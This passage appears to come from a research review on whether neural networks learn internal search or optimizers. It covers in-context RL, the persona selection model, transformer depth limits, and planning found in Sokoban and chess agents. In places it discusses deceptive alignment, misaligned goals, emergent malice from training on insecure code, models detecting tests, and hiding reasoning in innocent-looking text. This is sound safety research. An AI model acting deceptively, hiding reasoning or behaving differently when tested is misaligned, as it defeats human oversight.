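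One of the tasks, Dark Room, is a nine-by-nine grid with a goal the agent cannot see. The agent knows only its own position and gets a reward when it reaches the goal. In a harder version, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions, and fewer than 2,000 of them appeared in training. The transformer improved over successive attempts in both versions, and reached near-optimal performance on mostly unseen key and door combinations. It also learned to find a hidden platform in a three-dimensional maze from images.

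Two comparisons help explain what the network learned. A network trained only on the actions of fully trained experts mostly failed to improve on new tasks. The input also had to cover two to four attempts for the network to learn a near-optimal method, presumably because shorter inputs contain too little of the improvement.

The network also learned from fewer attempts than the algorithm it had imitated. This is because the original algorithm pooled experience from many agents running in parallel, so each agent's record showed faster progress than its experience alone could explain. The researchers got a similar effect with a single agent by keeping only every tenth attempt in its record.

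The post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* argues that these results are much weaker evidence of an internal optimizer than they first appear. The goal in Dark Room never moves between attempts, so a single success reveals where it is. A network could do well with the rule "if an earlier attempt ended in a reward, go back to where it ended, and otherwise wander about". The failure of expert training also fits this explanation, because experts always succeed, so their records never show how to respond to a missing reward. According to the post, the results would have been much more convincing if a network trained on Dark Room had learned a very different task, such as collecting keys and opening boxes.

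An experiment by Laskin and colleagues partly answers this objection. The network had to choose repeatedly among ten options. The odd-numbered options were usually the rewarded ones in training, but the even-numbered ones usually were in testing, and the network still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had learned from. It had therefore learned to respond to rewards and not just to favour certain options. But trying things and repeating what is rewarded is also a fairly simple rule, like the habits that could explain AdA's behaviour.

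Later work trains networks to imitate algorithms that plan. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) uses a task in which an agent has to identify a hidden target and can consult various tools, at a penalty, before answering. The best strategy compares the value of answering now with the value of every possible series of further consultations. A transformer trained on this strategy's choices matched them closely, and other transformers did the same for two simpler learning algorithms. The first transformer may not compare the options internally, since Wu and colleagues note that their tests do not identify a unique internal algorithm. Laskin and colleagues also expected their network to "amortise" the algorithm it imitated.

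Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined the internal workings of a transformer that learned planning tasks from rewards in its input. The tasks were modelled on rodent experiments. The network stored intermediate results as it went along and retrieved them when it had to decide. This strategy differs from both standard types, which are planning with a model of the environment and learning the value of actions without one.

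Wu and colleagues also trained transformers on rewards alone, without a planner to imitate. Transformers rewarded for the final outcome made choices closest to the best strategy, while those rewarded for immediate progress made choices closest to a short-sighted rule that considers only the next consultation. The researchers found the same difference when they further trained a small language model. So networks can learn to behave like planners without predicting one, and the choice of reward can matter more than whose behaviour they have seen.

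Human text differs from these training histories in ways that make the argument harder to apply. The histories record every action and reward of a single type of learner, in order, including failures. A published proof or finished report usually leaves out the failed attempts, and text seldom states how well each step worked. In that respect, much human text resembles the expert records that did not teach networks to improve. Some text, such as a long forum thread about a software bug, does show people learning. Language models are also trained on far more varied problems than those on a nine-by-nine grid, which makes a single memorized rule less useful. It's unclear which of these differences matters most.

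### When prediction requires a distinction

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) contains a theorem about when next-token prediction favours representing something about the world. To reach the lowest possible loss, a model has to distinguish two states of the world if they lead to different next-token probabilities in contexts that occur in training. Otherwise, it can treat them as the same without increasing its loss.

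The penalty for merging states is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\sum_x \pi_x\, \mathrm{JS}_x(c)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a group of states that the model does not distinguish, $\pi_x$ is the probability that the true state is in that group, and $\mathrm{JS}_x(c)$ measures how much the right predictions for those states differ in context $c$. The average is over the training contexts.

Suppose that half of all chess players are strong and half are weak. In a certain kind of position, strong players make a safe move 80 per cent of the time and weak players 20 per cent, and both make the same capture the rest of the time. A model that ignores skill can at best give each move 50 per cent, for a loss of 0.693. A model that knows the player's skill has a loss of 0.500. If one position in ten is of this kind, ignoring skill raises the average loss by about 0.019. If only one in ten thousand is, the increase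 is about 0.00002. Perfect prediction requires distinguishing strong players from weak ones in both cases, but Dalla Riva predicts that pressure towards simple representations will eliminate the least useful distinctions first.

The theorem also allows a model to be optimal in training and fail later. An honest clerk and a dishonest one who has never had a chance to steal may write identical reports. A model trained only on those reports gains no accuracy in training by distinguishing the two, so it will predict badly once an opportunity for theft arises.

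Dalla Riva tested the theory on small transformers and on multilingual editions of books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, with the language of the text as the state of the world. The theorem concerns the lowest possible loss, not what gradient descent finds. It also assumes that the model's representation depends directly on the true state, whereas a language model has to infer that state from text. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* reports some evidence that transformers do this for the hidden states of processes that generate training data. But the theorem requires only that a model distinguish certain states, which a huge lookup table could do without carrying out anyone's reasoning.

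### Assistants as characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, mostly selects and refines a character the model could already simulate. On this view, a user who talks to Claude is talking to something like a character in a story, and the character's traits explain most of what the assistant does. The three researchers work at Anthropic and say their idea builds on earlier work by Andreas, janus and others.

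Some of the evidence comes from odd side effects of training. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and it also expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. The proposed explanation is that a person who slips security holes into someone's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. This broader change doesn't occur when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it then isn't a sign of malice.

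Research on the models' internals also supports this. In GPT-4o, one of the models with this problem, the feature that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found a direction in several models' activations that separates the assistant from other characters and was present before post-training. *Persona vectors*, an earlier paper from Anthropic, identified patterns of activity that control a model's character traits.

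The emotion vectors provide more direct evidence that models reuse what they learn about people. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and calculated a score, similar to a chess rating, for each of 64 activities. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Representations that help predict people's feelings therefore also affect what the assistant says it would rather do. The experiment shows the model reusing a concept, but it doesn't show the model reusing a person's way of searching for a plan.

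The main open question is how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, as the post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* also points out. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the underlying network is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

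In between, the network might have a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Suppose that developers reward a model for keeping users engaged. It could learn to switch characters until one holds the user's interest, even if none of the characters cares about engagement. The network would then be searching over characters by its own criterion, which a description of the assistant's personality would not reveal. So far this is only a thought experiment.

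One of their results counts against the view that an assistant is purely a predictor. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result. The model chose the side that led to the harmless problem 88 per cent of the time and the other side 1 per cent. Before post-training, the model typically gave the two sides about equal probability across many versions of this test. After it, the assistant's preferences also affected text that was supposed to come from the user. That could mean that the network itself has acquired preferences, or only that post-training made the character's traits more likely everywhere.

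The account may also not hold as training changes. Networks that learn Go from random weights become very capable without any characters to draw on, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour in other ways. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could do the same in language models, but they did not find that their account became a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

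The account is also hard to refute. Marks and colleagues count human-like behaviour as evidence for it, but attribute strange mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the model portraying its character poorly. *A Case for Model Persona Research* is more cautious and defines personas as collections of tendencies that occur together, some of them perhaps specific to AI. Most of the evidence fits this looser version equally well.

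Experiments support the claim that large language models represent facts about agents and use them to make predictions, and that some of the same representations influence the assistant's own choices. The evidence that a network can learn an agent's procedure by predicting the agent, and then use that procedure on new problems, comes from small networks trained on unusually complete records of behaviour. Even in those networks, simple rules or amortized answers may explain the results. Language models might still look ahead or search, but these experiments do not show that any such ability comes from their models of people.

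## The argument from depth and capacity

Whatever makes a search useful, a network can run one only if it has enough room and enough time. Larger and deeper networks have more of both, so they might be more likely to contain internal optimizers. This argument combines three claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others:

1. A bigger network can represent a search, meaning that some setting of its weights would carry one out.
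2. A deeper network has time to run the search before it has to produce an output.
3. Training can find those weights through a series of small improvements.

Hubinger and colleagues argue mainly from capacity. They say that the wider the range of algorithms a network can represent, the more likely training is to find one that searches, if searching improves performance. They expect this especially in designs such as recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step.

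Some parts of a search are easy to represent. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the higher of two scores is

$$\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b).$$

With scores of 5 and 3, this gives $3 + 2 = 5$. *Inner Optimization Mechanisms in Neural Nets*, a short forum post, describes how ordinary layers could select among candidates in this way, using a slightly larger circuit to carry each candidate along with its score. As in a knockout tournament, three rounds are enough to pick the best of eight. Comparing finished candidates therefore takes little depth, but working out what each would lead to can take much more, because later consequences depend on earlier ones.

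### Eight links in three layers

Suppose a network receives a list of roads between towns and has to determine whether two of the towns are connected. If the only route between them consists of eight roads, a network that follows one road per layer needs eight layers.

The network can do better if it keeps a list, for every town, of the towns that can be reached from it. The first layer joins each town's links to those of its neighbours, giving routes of two links. The second layer joins pairs of these routes into routes of four links, and the third reaches eight. This requires a wider network, because it has to keep track of every town at once, including those that turn out not to matter.

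Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, show that an attention step can even triple the distance each list covers. Suppose each town's list includes all towns within $r$ links. For each town, an attention step can find the towns whose lists overlap with that town's list, which may be up to $2r$ links away, and copy their lists, which extend another $r$ links.

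| Method | Links covered by 3 layers | Layers for 8 links | Layers for 1,000 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one link per layer | 3 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Join two segments per layer | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Join three segments per layer | 27 | 2 | 7 |

Ye and colleagues prove that $3^L$ links is the exact limit for a simplified transformer with $L$ layers and no negative weights. Some setting of the weights handles every graph whose longest shortest path is within this limit, but no setting handles every graph whose longest shortest path is one link longer. The networks they trained were reliable up to the same limit, 9 links for two layers and 27 for three, even though their weights could be negative.

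### The limits of a fixed number of layers

Some inputs are too long for a network with a fixed number of layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) builds on earlier proofs that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems in a fixed number of stages, however long the input, using a reasonable number of gates that can count how many of their inputs are on. Most computer scientists believe that this class excludes the problem of determining whether two points in a graph are connected by a path.

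These limits are conditional because they assume that certain classes of problem really are different, which nobody has proved. A related result in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relies on a conjecture that computers working in parallel need a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. None of these limits relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or similar assumptions about exactly how long hard problems take, so refuting those assumptions would not remove the limits.

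A little extra depth is enough to solve the connectivity problem. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that solves it for $n$ points with

$$18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

layers. With 128 points this is 32 layers, as many as some small language models have, and 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion points. But the construction also needs $n^3$ blank padding tokens as working space. That is about 2 million tokens for 128 points, and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion. For large graphs, a network would run out of room long before it ran out of layers.

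Extra width is a poor substitute for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. They also trained networks to track five objects through a series of rearrangements, a task with no known shortcut. From fitted curves, they estimate that a six-layer network of width 512 could follow about 23 rearrangements. Doubling the width raises the estimate to about 30, while quadrupling the number of layers raises it to about 310. Training found solutions that made good use of depth in this task, although tracking objects isn't a search.

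If another widely believed conjecture is true, a network whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input size can't work out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. A search that has to simulate a long chain of events, each depending on the last, could also need more layers than that.

### Memory, written reasoning and loops

A network can also compute for longer by carrying results from one step to the next, as a recurrent network does when it passes activations forward. Hubinger and colleagues expected this to favour internal optimizers, because a network that can save intermediate results doesn't have to finish its search before its first output.

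A transformer can use its activations for earlier tokens, but this adds no consecutive steps of computation. Layer 10 can read only what the first nine layers computed at those positions, so information still passes through each layer at most once. When the transformer writes a token, however, that token becomes input to the first layer, and the next forward pass can build on it. Written reasoning therefore lets a transformer run a search with more consecutive steps than its layers allow in one pass.

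In theory, a transformer must write out a fair number of steps before they expand what it can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer remains within TC⁰. Logarithmic growth in the number of layers is enough to solve graph connectivity. Layers are more efficient here because each one updates every position at once, while a written step adds a single token.

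A *looped* transformer repeats a block of layers, with the same weights each time. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for graph connectivity works in this form, with 17 initial layers, a two-layer block that repeats $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times, and one final layer. The network can handle larger graphs by repeating the block more times, without new weights. Looping answers part of Vendrov's objection that search within search helps only networks that can reuse their layers. A looped transformer could learn the joining step once, instead of separately in each layer as an ordinary transformer must.

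### Whether training can find a search

Hubinger and colleagues call the third claim *reachability*. Because gradient descent moves by small improvements, it needs a route to the search along which performance rises more or less steadily. This requirement is less strict if training can easily escape solutions that are better than all their neighbours but not the best available.

Whether training produces an internal optimizer also depends on how much the path of training affects the result. The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* contrasts two views. On one, similar training runs can end in very different networks, so the chance of getting a particular algorithm depends on how many changes it takes to build and how much each change helps. On the other, nearly all runs end in the same simple solution. There is evidence for both. Copies of the language model BERT generalized very differently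 after further training on the same data, but some networks trained on arithmetic reliably find the exact algorithm after training for a long time without it. If the second view is right, the difficulty of reaching an optimizer through a series of small changes is a much weaker obstacle.

Joining paths looks like a favourable case for gradient descent, because even a partial version is useful. A network that can follow two links answers more questions than one that can follow only one. Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether training finds such a method. Their transformers received a graph of one-way links, a start and a goal, and had to name the next point on a path from the start to the goal. Finding a proof from a list of if-then statements is the same problem in another form.

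The network's performance depended heavily on its training graphs. In simple random graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a network trained on these did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. A network trained on an even mixture of distances, in graphs designed to make shortcuts useless, was almost perfect on all three kinds of test graph. The researchers studied how it worked by altering individual attention weights and parts of the input and tracing the effects. In nearly all the cases they examined, the network joined paths, storing for each point a set of others reachable from it. They did not find this method when they ran the same analysis on an untrained network.

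Path joining is arguably a search by this debate's definition, since the network evaluates the possible next points and selects one that leads to the goal. It evaluates all the routes in parallel. But the goal comes from the input, so the network need not have one of its own.

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell as the graphs grew, almost to zero on the largest. More capacity didn't fix this. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner, but the training needed to get from there to the full solution had no clear relation to network size. This counts against the idea that networks easily learn to search once they have the capacity.

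In theory, a transformer that can write enough intermediate steps can carry out any computation. When Saparov and colleagues trained networks to predict the next step of a written search, three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but larger graphs remained harder to learn. Larger networks needed fewer examples, though not less computation overall. The networks were tiny and trained from scratch, and the researchers accept that much larger ones, or training that gradually gets harder, might work better. They predict that standard training will not teach future transformers to search, but their results provide little evidence about language models that first learn from text and then practise long written reasoning.

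Ye and colleagues explain one way training can fail to produce a search that the network has the capacity to run. They trained two-layer transformers to determine which points are connected in random graphs of 20 points. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten points. The longest path in such a chain has nine links, which is within the limit for two layers.

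The networks had learned the shortcut of predicting that two points were connected if both had many links. A two-layer network can't follow a path of 12 links, so on a training graph with such a path, joining paths gives the wrong answer, while the shortcut may give the right one. Training on many such graphs strengthens the shortcut. On graphs whose paths are short enough for the network to follow, joining paths works, and training penalizes the shortcut for predicting that unconnected pairs are connected. Ye and colleagues prove this for their simplified transformer, under some further assumptions. When they removed the training graphs with paths longer than nine links, standard two-layer transformers also learned a method that worked on the chains.

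So tasks that are too hard for a network can push it towards heuristics. More depth might favour search by letting the network solve more of the training tasks. But adding layers did not help when Ye and colleagues kept the training graphs the same. Training only on easy examples can also be a problem. In a one-layer version with a limit of three links, networks trained only on paths of up to two links did not learn to handle three. Depth seems to help most when the training data includes problems near the network's limit.

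### More room for heuristics

More capacity can also make search less likely, because a small network has to rely on compact methods, which might include a search, while a large one has room for more heuristics. The Alignment Forum commenter who thought heuristics could reach any level of performance predicted that if a network did contain something like a tree search, training a larger one in the same way would make the search disappear.

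The regression experiments support this to some extent, since larger networks needed more training tasks before they stopped memorizing. But memorizing only helps if situations recur. For one map with 20 towns, a table of first steps needs just 380 entries, one for each pair of start and destination. If every problem comes with a new map, the network would need a table for each of the $2^{190}$ possible maps, which is more than any network could store.

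People seem to switch between search and stored rules. Another participant in the forum discussion described a child learning logic puzzles. She began each new game with trial and error and a lot of backtracking, then with practice recognized solutions earlier and earlier, sometimes immediately. When the puzzles got harder, she went back to trial and error. A growing network might similarly replace search with heuristics on familiar problems but still need search for problems at the edge of its ability.

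The clearest example of a task where heuristics seem to fail is the hashing game from the same discussion, in which players add an A or a B to a string that is scrambled after each turn. There are only $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways to play ten turns, so a program can check them all. But the game as originally described always starts from an empty string, so there are only 1,023 positions in which a player has to move, and a large network could memorize the right move for each. The game has to start from a random string to prevent this, as in a one-player version the same participant proposed.

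Even then, it isn't clear that a network would learn to search. The hash function in the example, SHA-256, has 64 sequential rounds, so ten turns require 640 rounds. A network with a hundred layers probably couldn't simulate even one complete game in a forward pass, although it could with loops or enough written steps. A task can therefore leave no room for heuristics and also be too deep for the network to search.

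The commenter who had limited the claim to "realistic" tasks later expected that a network might get some accuracy on the random version without memorizing it. Another participant suggested machine learning itself as a realistic task that needs search. The first commenter replied that people learn reasonably well without search, depending on how loosely one defines "search".

### Penalties on running time

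If search takes time, penalizing time should discourage it. Training should then favor networks that have useful rules worked out in advance over networks that search for an answer on each run. Hubinger and colleagues state this idea as a speculative conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic-gate circuit that solves a problem can be an internal optimizer.

The conjecture grew out of a question Paul Christiano asked in 2018, in *Open question*. Christiano worried about a predictor containing an agent that has its own goals and predicts well only because doing so serves them. Such an agent has to work out whether it should predict well. A smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict well, which would also remove the risk that the agent later decides not to. Christiano had no proof. One difficulty is that the agent's reasoning could be so scrambled with the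 rest of the circuit that no efficient procedure could separate them.

This reasoning applies better to goals than to search. A circuit can skip the decision about whether to solve a problem and still have to search for the solution. So even if Christiano's intuition is right, the smallest circuit might search without having a goal of its own.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a conditional argument against relying on small circuits. Suppose that for some collection of tasks, such as classifying images from a set of labelled examples, the smallest circuit finds a good policy and then runs it, and that on one of these tasks the policy it finds behaves deceptively. Then the smallest circuit for a single task that combines them all is also deceptive. The size penalty applies to the whole circuit, but nothing makes the circuit search for small or fast policies.

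The main objection was that the smallest circuit wouldn't need to search for a policy, because it could have the right one built in. Hubinger answered that a table of policies grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure does not. For example, if the task is to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, it is hard to see what would beat gradient descent or something similar. The critic still expected good heuristics to be faster on most structured problems, and saw learning as something to use when one doesn't know enough to write down the solution. The bowl example makes the general conjecture look doubtful, but gives little indication of which ordinary tasks are like that.

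Standard training has no such penalty anyway. In the discussion of *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov pointed out that gradient descent holds the amount of computation fixed, so a network gains nothing by finishing early.

Penalizing time might make internal optimizers less common, but make those that do arise more likely to have the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an optimizer with the training objective as its own goal has to work out, on each run, how its options bear on that objective. Simpler goals that usually lead to the same result would save it time. For example, people avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts, but somebody who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that an injury might slightly reduce their chances twenty years later.

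### How language models use their layers

Language models have dozens of layers, but it isn't clear that they use them for long chains of reasoning. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and measured how the later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects on later computation. Layers in the second half had little influence on each other and hardly any on later tokens, although they still mattered for the current prediction. These later layers seem mostly to adjust the probabilities for the next token.

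If a model breaks a problem into parts and combines the answers, it should use its later layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this as mathematics problems got harder or as questions required linking more facts. When they compared a shallow Qwen model with a deeper one, they found that layers at the same relative depth in the two models corresponded best. The deeper model seemed to spread the same kind of computation over more layers.

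This is fairly strong evidence that these models don't routinely use extra depth for longer searches. But it doesn't rule out a parallel method such as path joining, because a question with four links would need only one more layer than a question with two. Deeper models perform better on average, even after accounting for other differences in scale, so the extra layers do help.

Another approach is to measure what models can do without writing out any reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extended earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt to 14 models and 43 collections of problems. For each model, they estimated how long a person takes on problems that the model solves half the time when it has to answer immediately. This was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, the strongest model they tested. The figure for frontier models has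 doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, though the plausible range is 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it would reach about 25 minutes by 2030.

We can't tell how many steps a model took from the three minutes a person would need. The model might recall the answer or use a heuristic that people don't have, and some of the problems did test factual knowledge. Another AI model also estimated the human times for many of the problems. But the result shows that models are becoming able to do more in a single forward pass, even if its depth limits how long a chain of reasoning can be. Ward and colleagues think that three minutes might be enough for a model to judge whether it is being tested, but probably not for complex long-term planning.

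On software tasks where models can write out their reasoning, the comparable figure has doubled about every 182 days, and the two trends diverged after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since then to written reasoning. Much of the extra time models now have for search therefore comes from writing text that people can read, although a model could learn to hide some of its reasoning in innocent-looking text.

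Greenblatt also tried putting filler, such as a count from 1 to some number, between the problem and the model's answer. If this improves the answers, the extra positions may be giving the model more room to compute. A commenter suggested that the filler might instead signal that a correct answer is expected. In the theory, fixed filler adds width but not depth, because the model doesn't choose the tokens and can't use them to pass results back to its first layer.

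Looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly, would add depth without generating any text. Merrill and Sabharwal cite 2025 experiments in which Geiping and colleagues repeated layers to give a model more computation for reasoning problems, but leave open whether looping can efficiently replace long written reasoning in practice. Csordás and colleagues found hints that MoEUT, which also reuses its layers, makes better use of depth than standard transformers. If such models become competitive, they could run longer searches in their activations. Researchers would need probes and interventions to find these searches.

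## Search found inside game-playing networks

Researchers have looked for internal searches mostly in networks that play games, because anyone who knows a game's rules can say what a plan would look like and check whether the network's plan would work. The two best-studied cases are an agent for Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, and the network inside a strong chess engine.

### An agent that plays better when it waits

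Each Sokoban level in these experiments has four boxes, four targets and an eight-by-eight playable area. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again.

In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning would discover planning by itself. They gave their network no planner and no model of the game. Their design, the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a stack of layers with memory. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, and the layer updates each square mainly from that square and its neighbours. The network can run through the stack several times before each move (each run is called a tick). Later studies mostly used three layers and three ticks, or nine consecutive layers of computation per move. The memory also carries over to the next move.

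In the version studied by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the agent gets 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. It isn't rewarded directly for planning. The agent trained on 900,000 levels.

The first sign of search was that the agent solves more levels when it gets extra computation before moving. Showing it the opening position ten times before its first move raises its solve rate by 4.7 per cent. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that this benefit appears within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then grows on hard levels but shrinks on medium ones, perhaps because the trained agent can solve those without the extra computation.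 The agent also often pauses for a few steps before acting, and its plan changes faster during these pauses.

This behaviour fits a search, but a set of heuristics that gradually tidies up its own output might also improve with time.

### Reading and rewriting the agent's plans

Bush and colleagues applied their three-part test for planning to a DRC agent with three layers and three ticks. They guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square. Alongside the probes for box pushes, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square. Both kinds of probe could also output "never".

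Each probe read only the 32 activations for its own square and had 160 adjustable weights, so it had little capacity to compute a plan by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw board. The decoded routes usually connected boxes to targets, with an occasional gap.

Being able to predict an agent's future actions from its activations is weak evidence that it plans, though. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to predict the next five actions of several Sokoban agents. Access to the activations helped moderately with both a DRC agent and a simpler agent that shows no sign of planning. The simpler agent's activations may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

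Bush and colleagues therefore also looked at how the decoded plans changed. In 1,000 episodes, they made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the plans became steadily better predictors of the agent's later actions. In some levels, the agent planned an obvious route for a box, abandoned that route because it was blocked, and found a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they are less systematic than the rest of the study.

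The researchers tested the interventions on two types of level, with 200 levels of each. In one type, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other, it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, it took the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The agent had to fill in the rest of the long route itself.

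| Where they intervened | Long walk taken | With random vectors | Long push taken | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' results for walking varied widely, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points across sets. The last layer's result for pushing boxes is therefore the cleanest comparison, and it is strong evidence that the decoded plans guide the agent's actions.

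The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often along several routes at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method in which two searches start at opposite ends and meet in the middle. It suits a network that can extend a route by only about one square per layer, because working from both ends completes a 12-square route in about six rounds instead of 12.

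In supplementary experiments, Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in DRC agents without repeated ticks and in a DRC agent that played a different game, Mini PacMan. They also found it in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, a layered network without recurrent memory. Planning therefore doesn't seem to require repeated ticks or recurrence.

Du and Chung (2026) checked this work in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* by giving a team of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and asking whether it forms plans. The agents had neither internet access nor the original results. Over three runs, the team recovered an average of 75.8 per cent of the original findings. It was better at finding the representations than at intervening on them, and it missed that the network searches from both ends. The check is only partly independent, because the two studies share an author and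 the original paper may have been in the AI models' training data.

### The algorithm in the weights

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's weights and confirmed that it searches from both ends. The three layers of their DRC together have 96 channels, each a grid of numbers corresponding to the board. They found that 59 of them hold parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right.

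Erasing what the 59 plan channels had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also tested a random 37 of the plan channels, and erasing those cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. It marks short pieces of route next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
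2. It extends each piece by copying its high values to the next square. Weaker connections start turns, so a route tends to go straight on until something blocks it.
3. Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative values, which stop a route from running through or past them.
4. The negative value at a dead end spreads back along the route. The route fades, and another one can grow from an earlier junction.
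5. If a box could leave its square in two directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by changing the network. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the network stopped backtracking and instead planned a route through the wall. When they removed the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and connections.

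The mechanism for choosing between directions appeared after about 19 million of two billion training steps. Hubinger and colleagues had worried that gradient descent might not reach a search through small improvements, but here it did so early. Perhaps even a partial search is useful, as it is for joining paths in a graph. It could help, for instance, when a box is close to its target.

The agent sometimes works on one box, switches to another and then returns to the first, and the researchers don't know how it decides when to switch. Slightly moving an obstacle or the agent can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

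### Does the agent have an objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their agent is a mesa-optimizer, and that this settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They compare the strength of a route in the plan channels to a value function, which scores actions by how good their results are expected to be. Targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the network selects the strongest one.

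This value differs from the training reward in one respect. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the strength of a route doesn't measure its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route is the first to connect a box with a target.

To show this, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven. Each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network took the longer route, scoring roughly 0.6 points less than it would have on the shorter one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it took the shorter one.

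The agent's criterion is therefore something like "the route that connects first and most strongly". On ordinary levels, following it leads to nearly the same choices as maximizing the reward would. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that internal optimizers might use such simpler substitutes because they take less computation. The mismatch is harmless, and the researchers had to tamper with the agent's memory to produce it.

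It is harder to say whether the agent represents this criterion explicitly, as the 2019 definition requires. Taufeeque and colleagues found no place where the network adds up a score for a complete plan. The strength of a route reflects both how promising it is and how far the search has progressed. The agent clearly searches, since it generates routes, rejects some and chooses among the rest, but it has an explicit objective only if the definition is read loosely.

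The case that this agent has a goal is still stronger than it is for the regression networks that von Oswald and colleagues studied, because this criterion guides actions and works the same way on every level. But the agent's goal could differ from the intended one in ways that wouldn't show on these levels, because pushing boxes onto targets always earned a reward in training, just as every door in the toy maze was red.

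### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. The network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and the search explores where those moves lead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single forward pass. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board like a token.

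In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network sees this coming, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6. Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not, and found three kinds of evidence for look-ahead:

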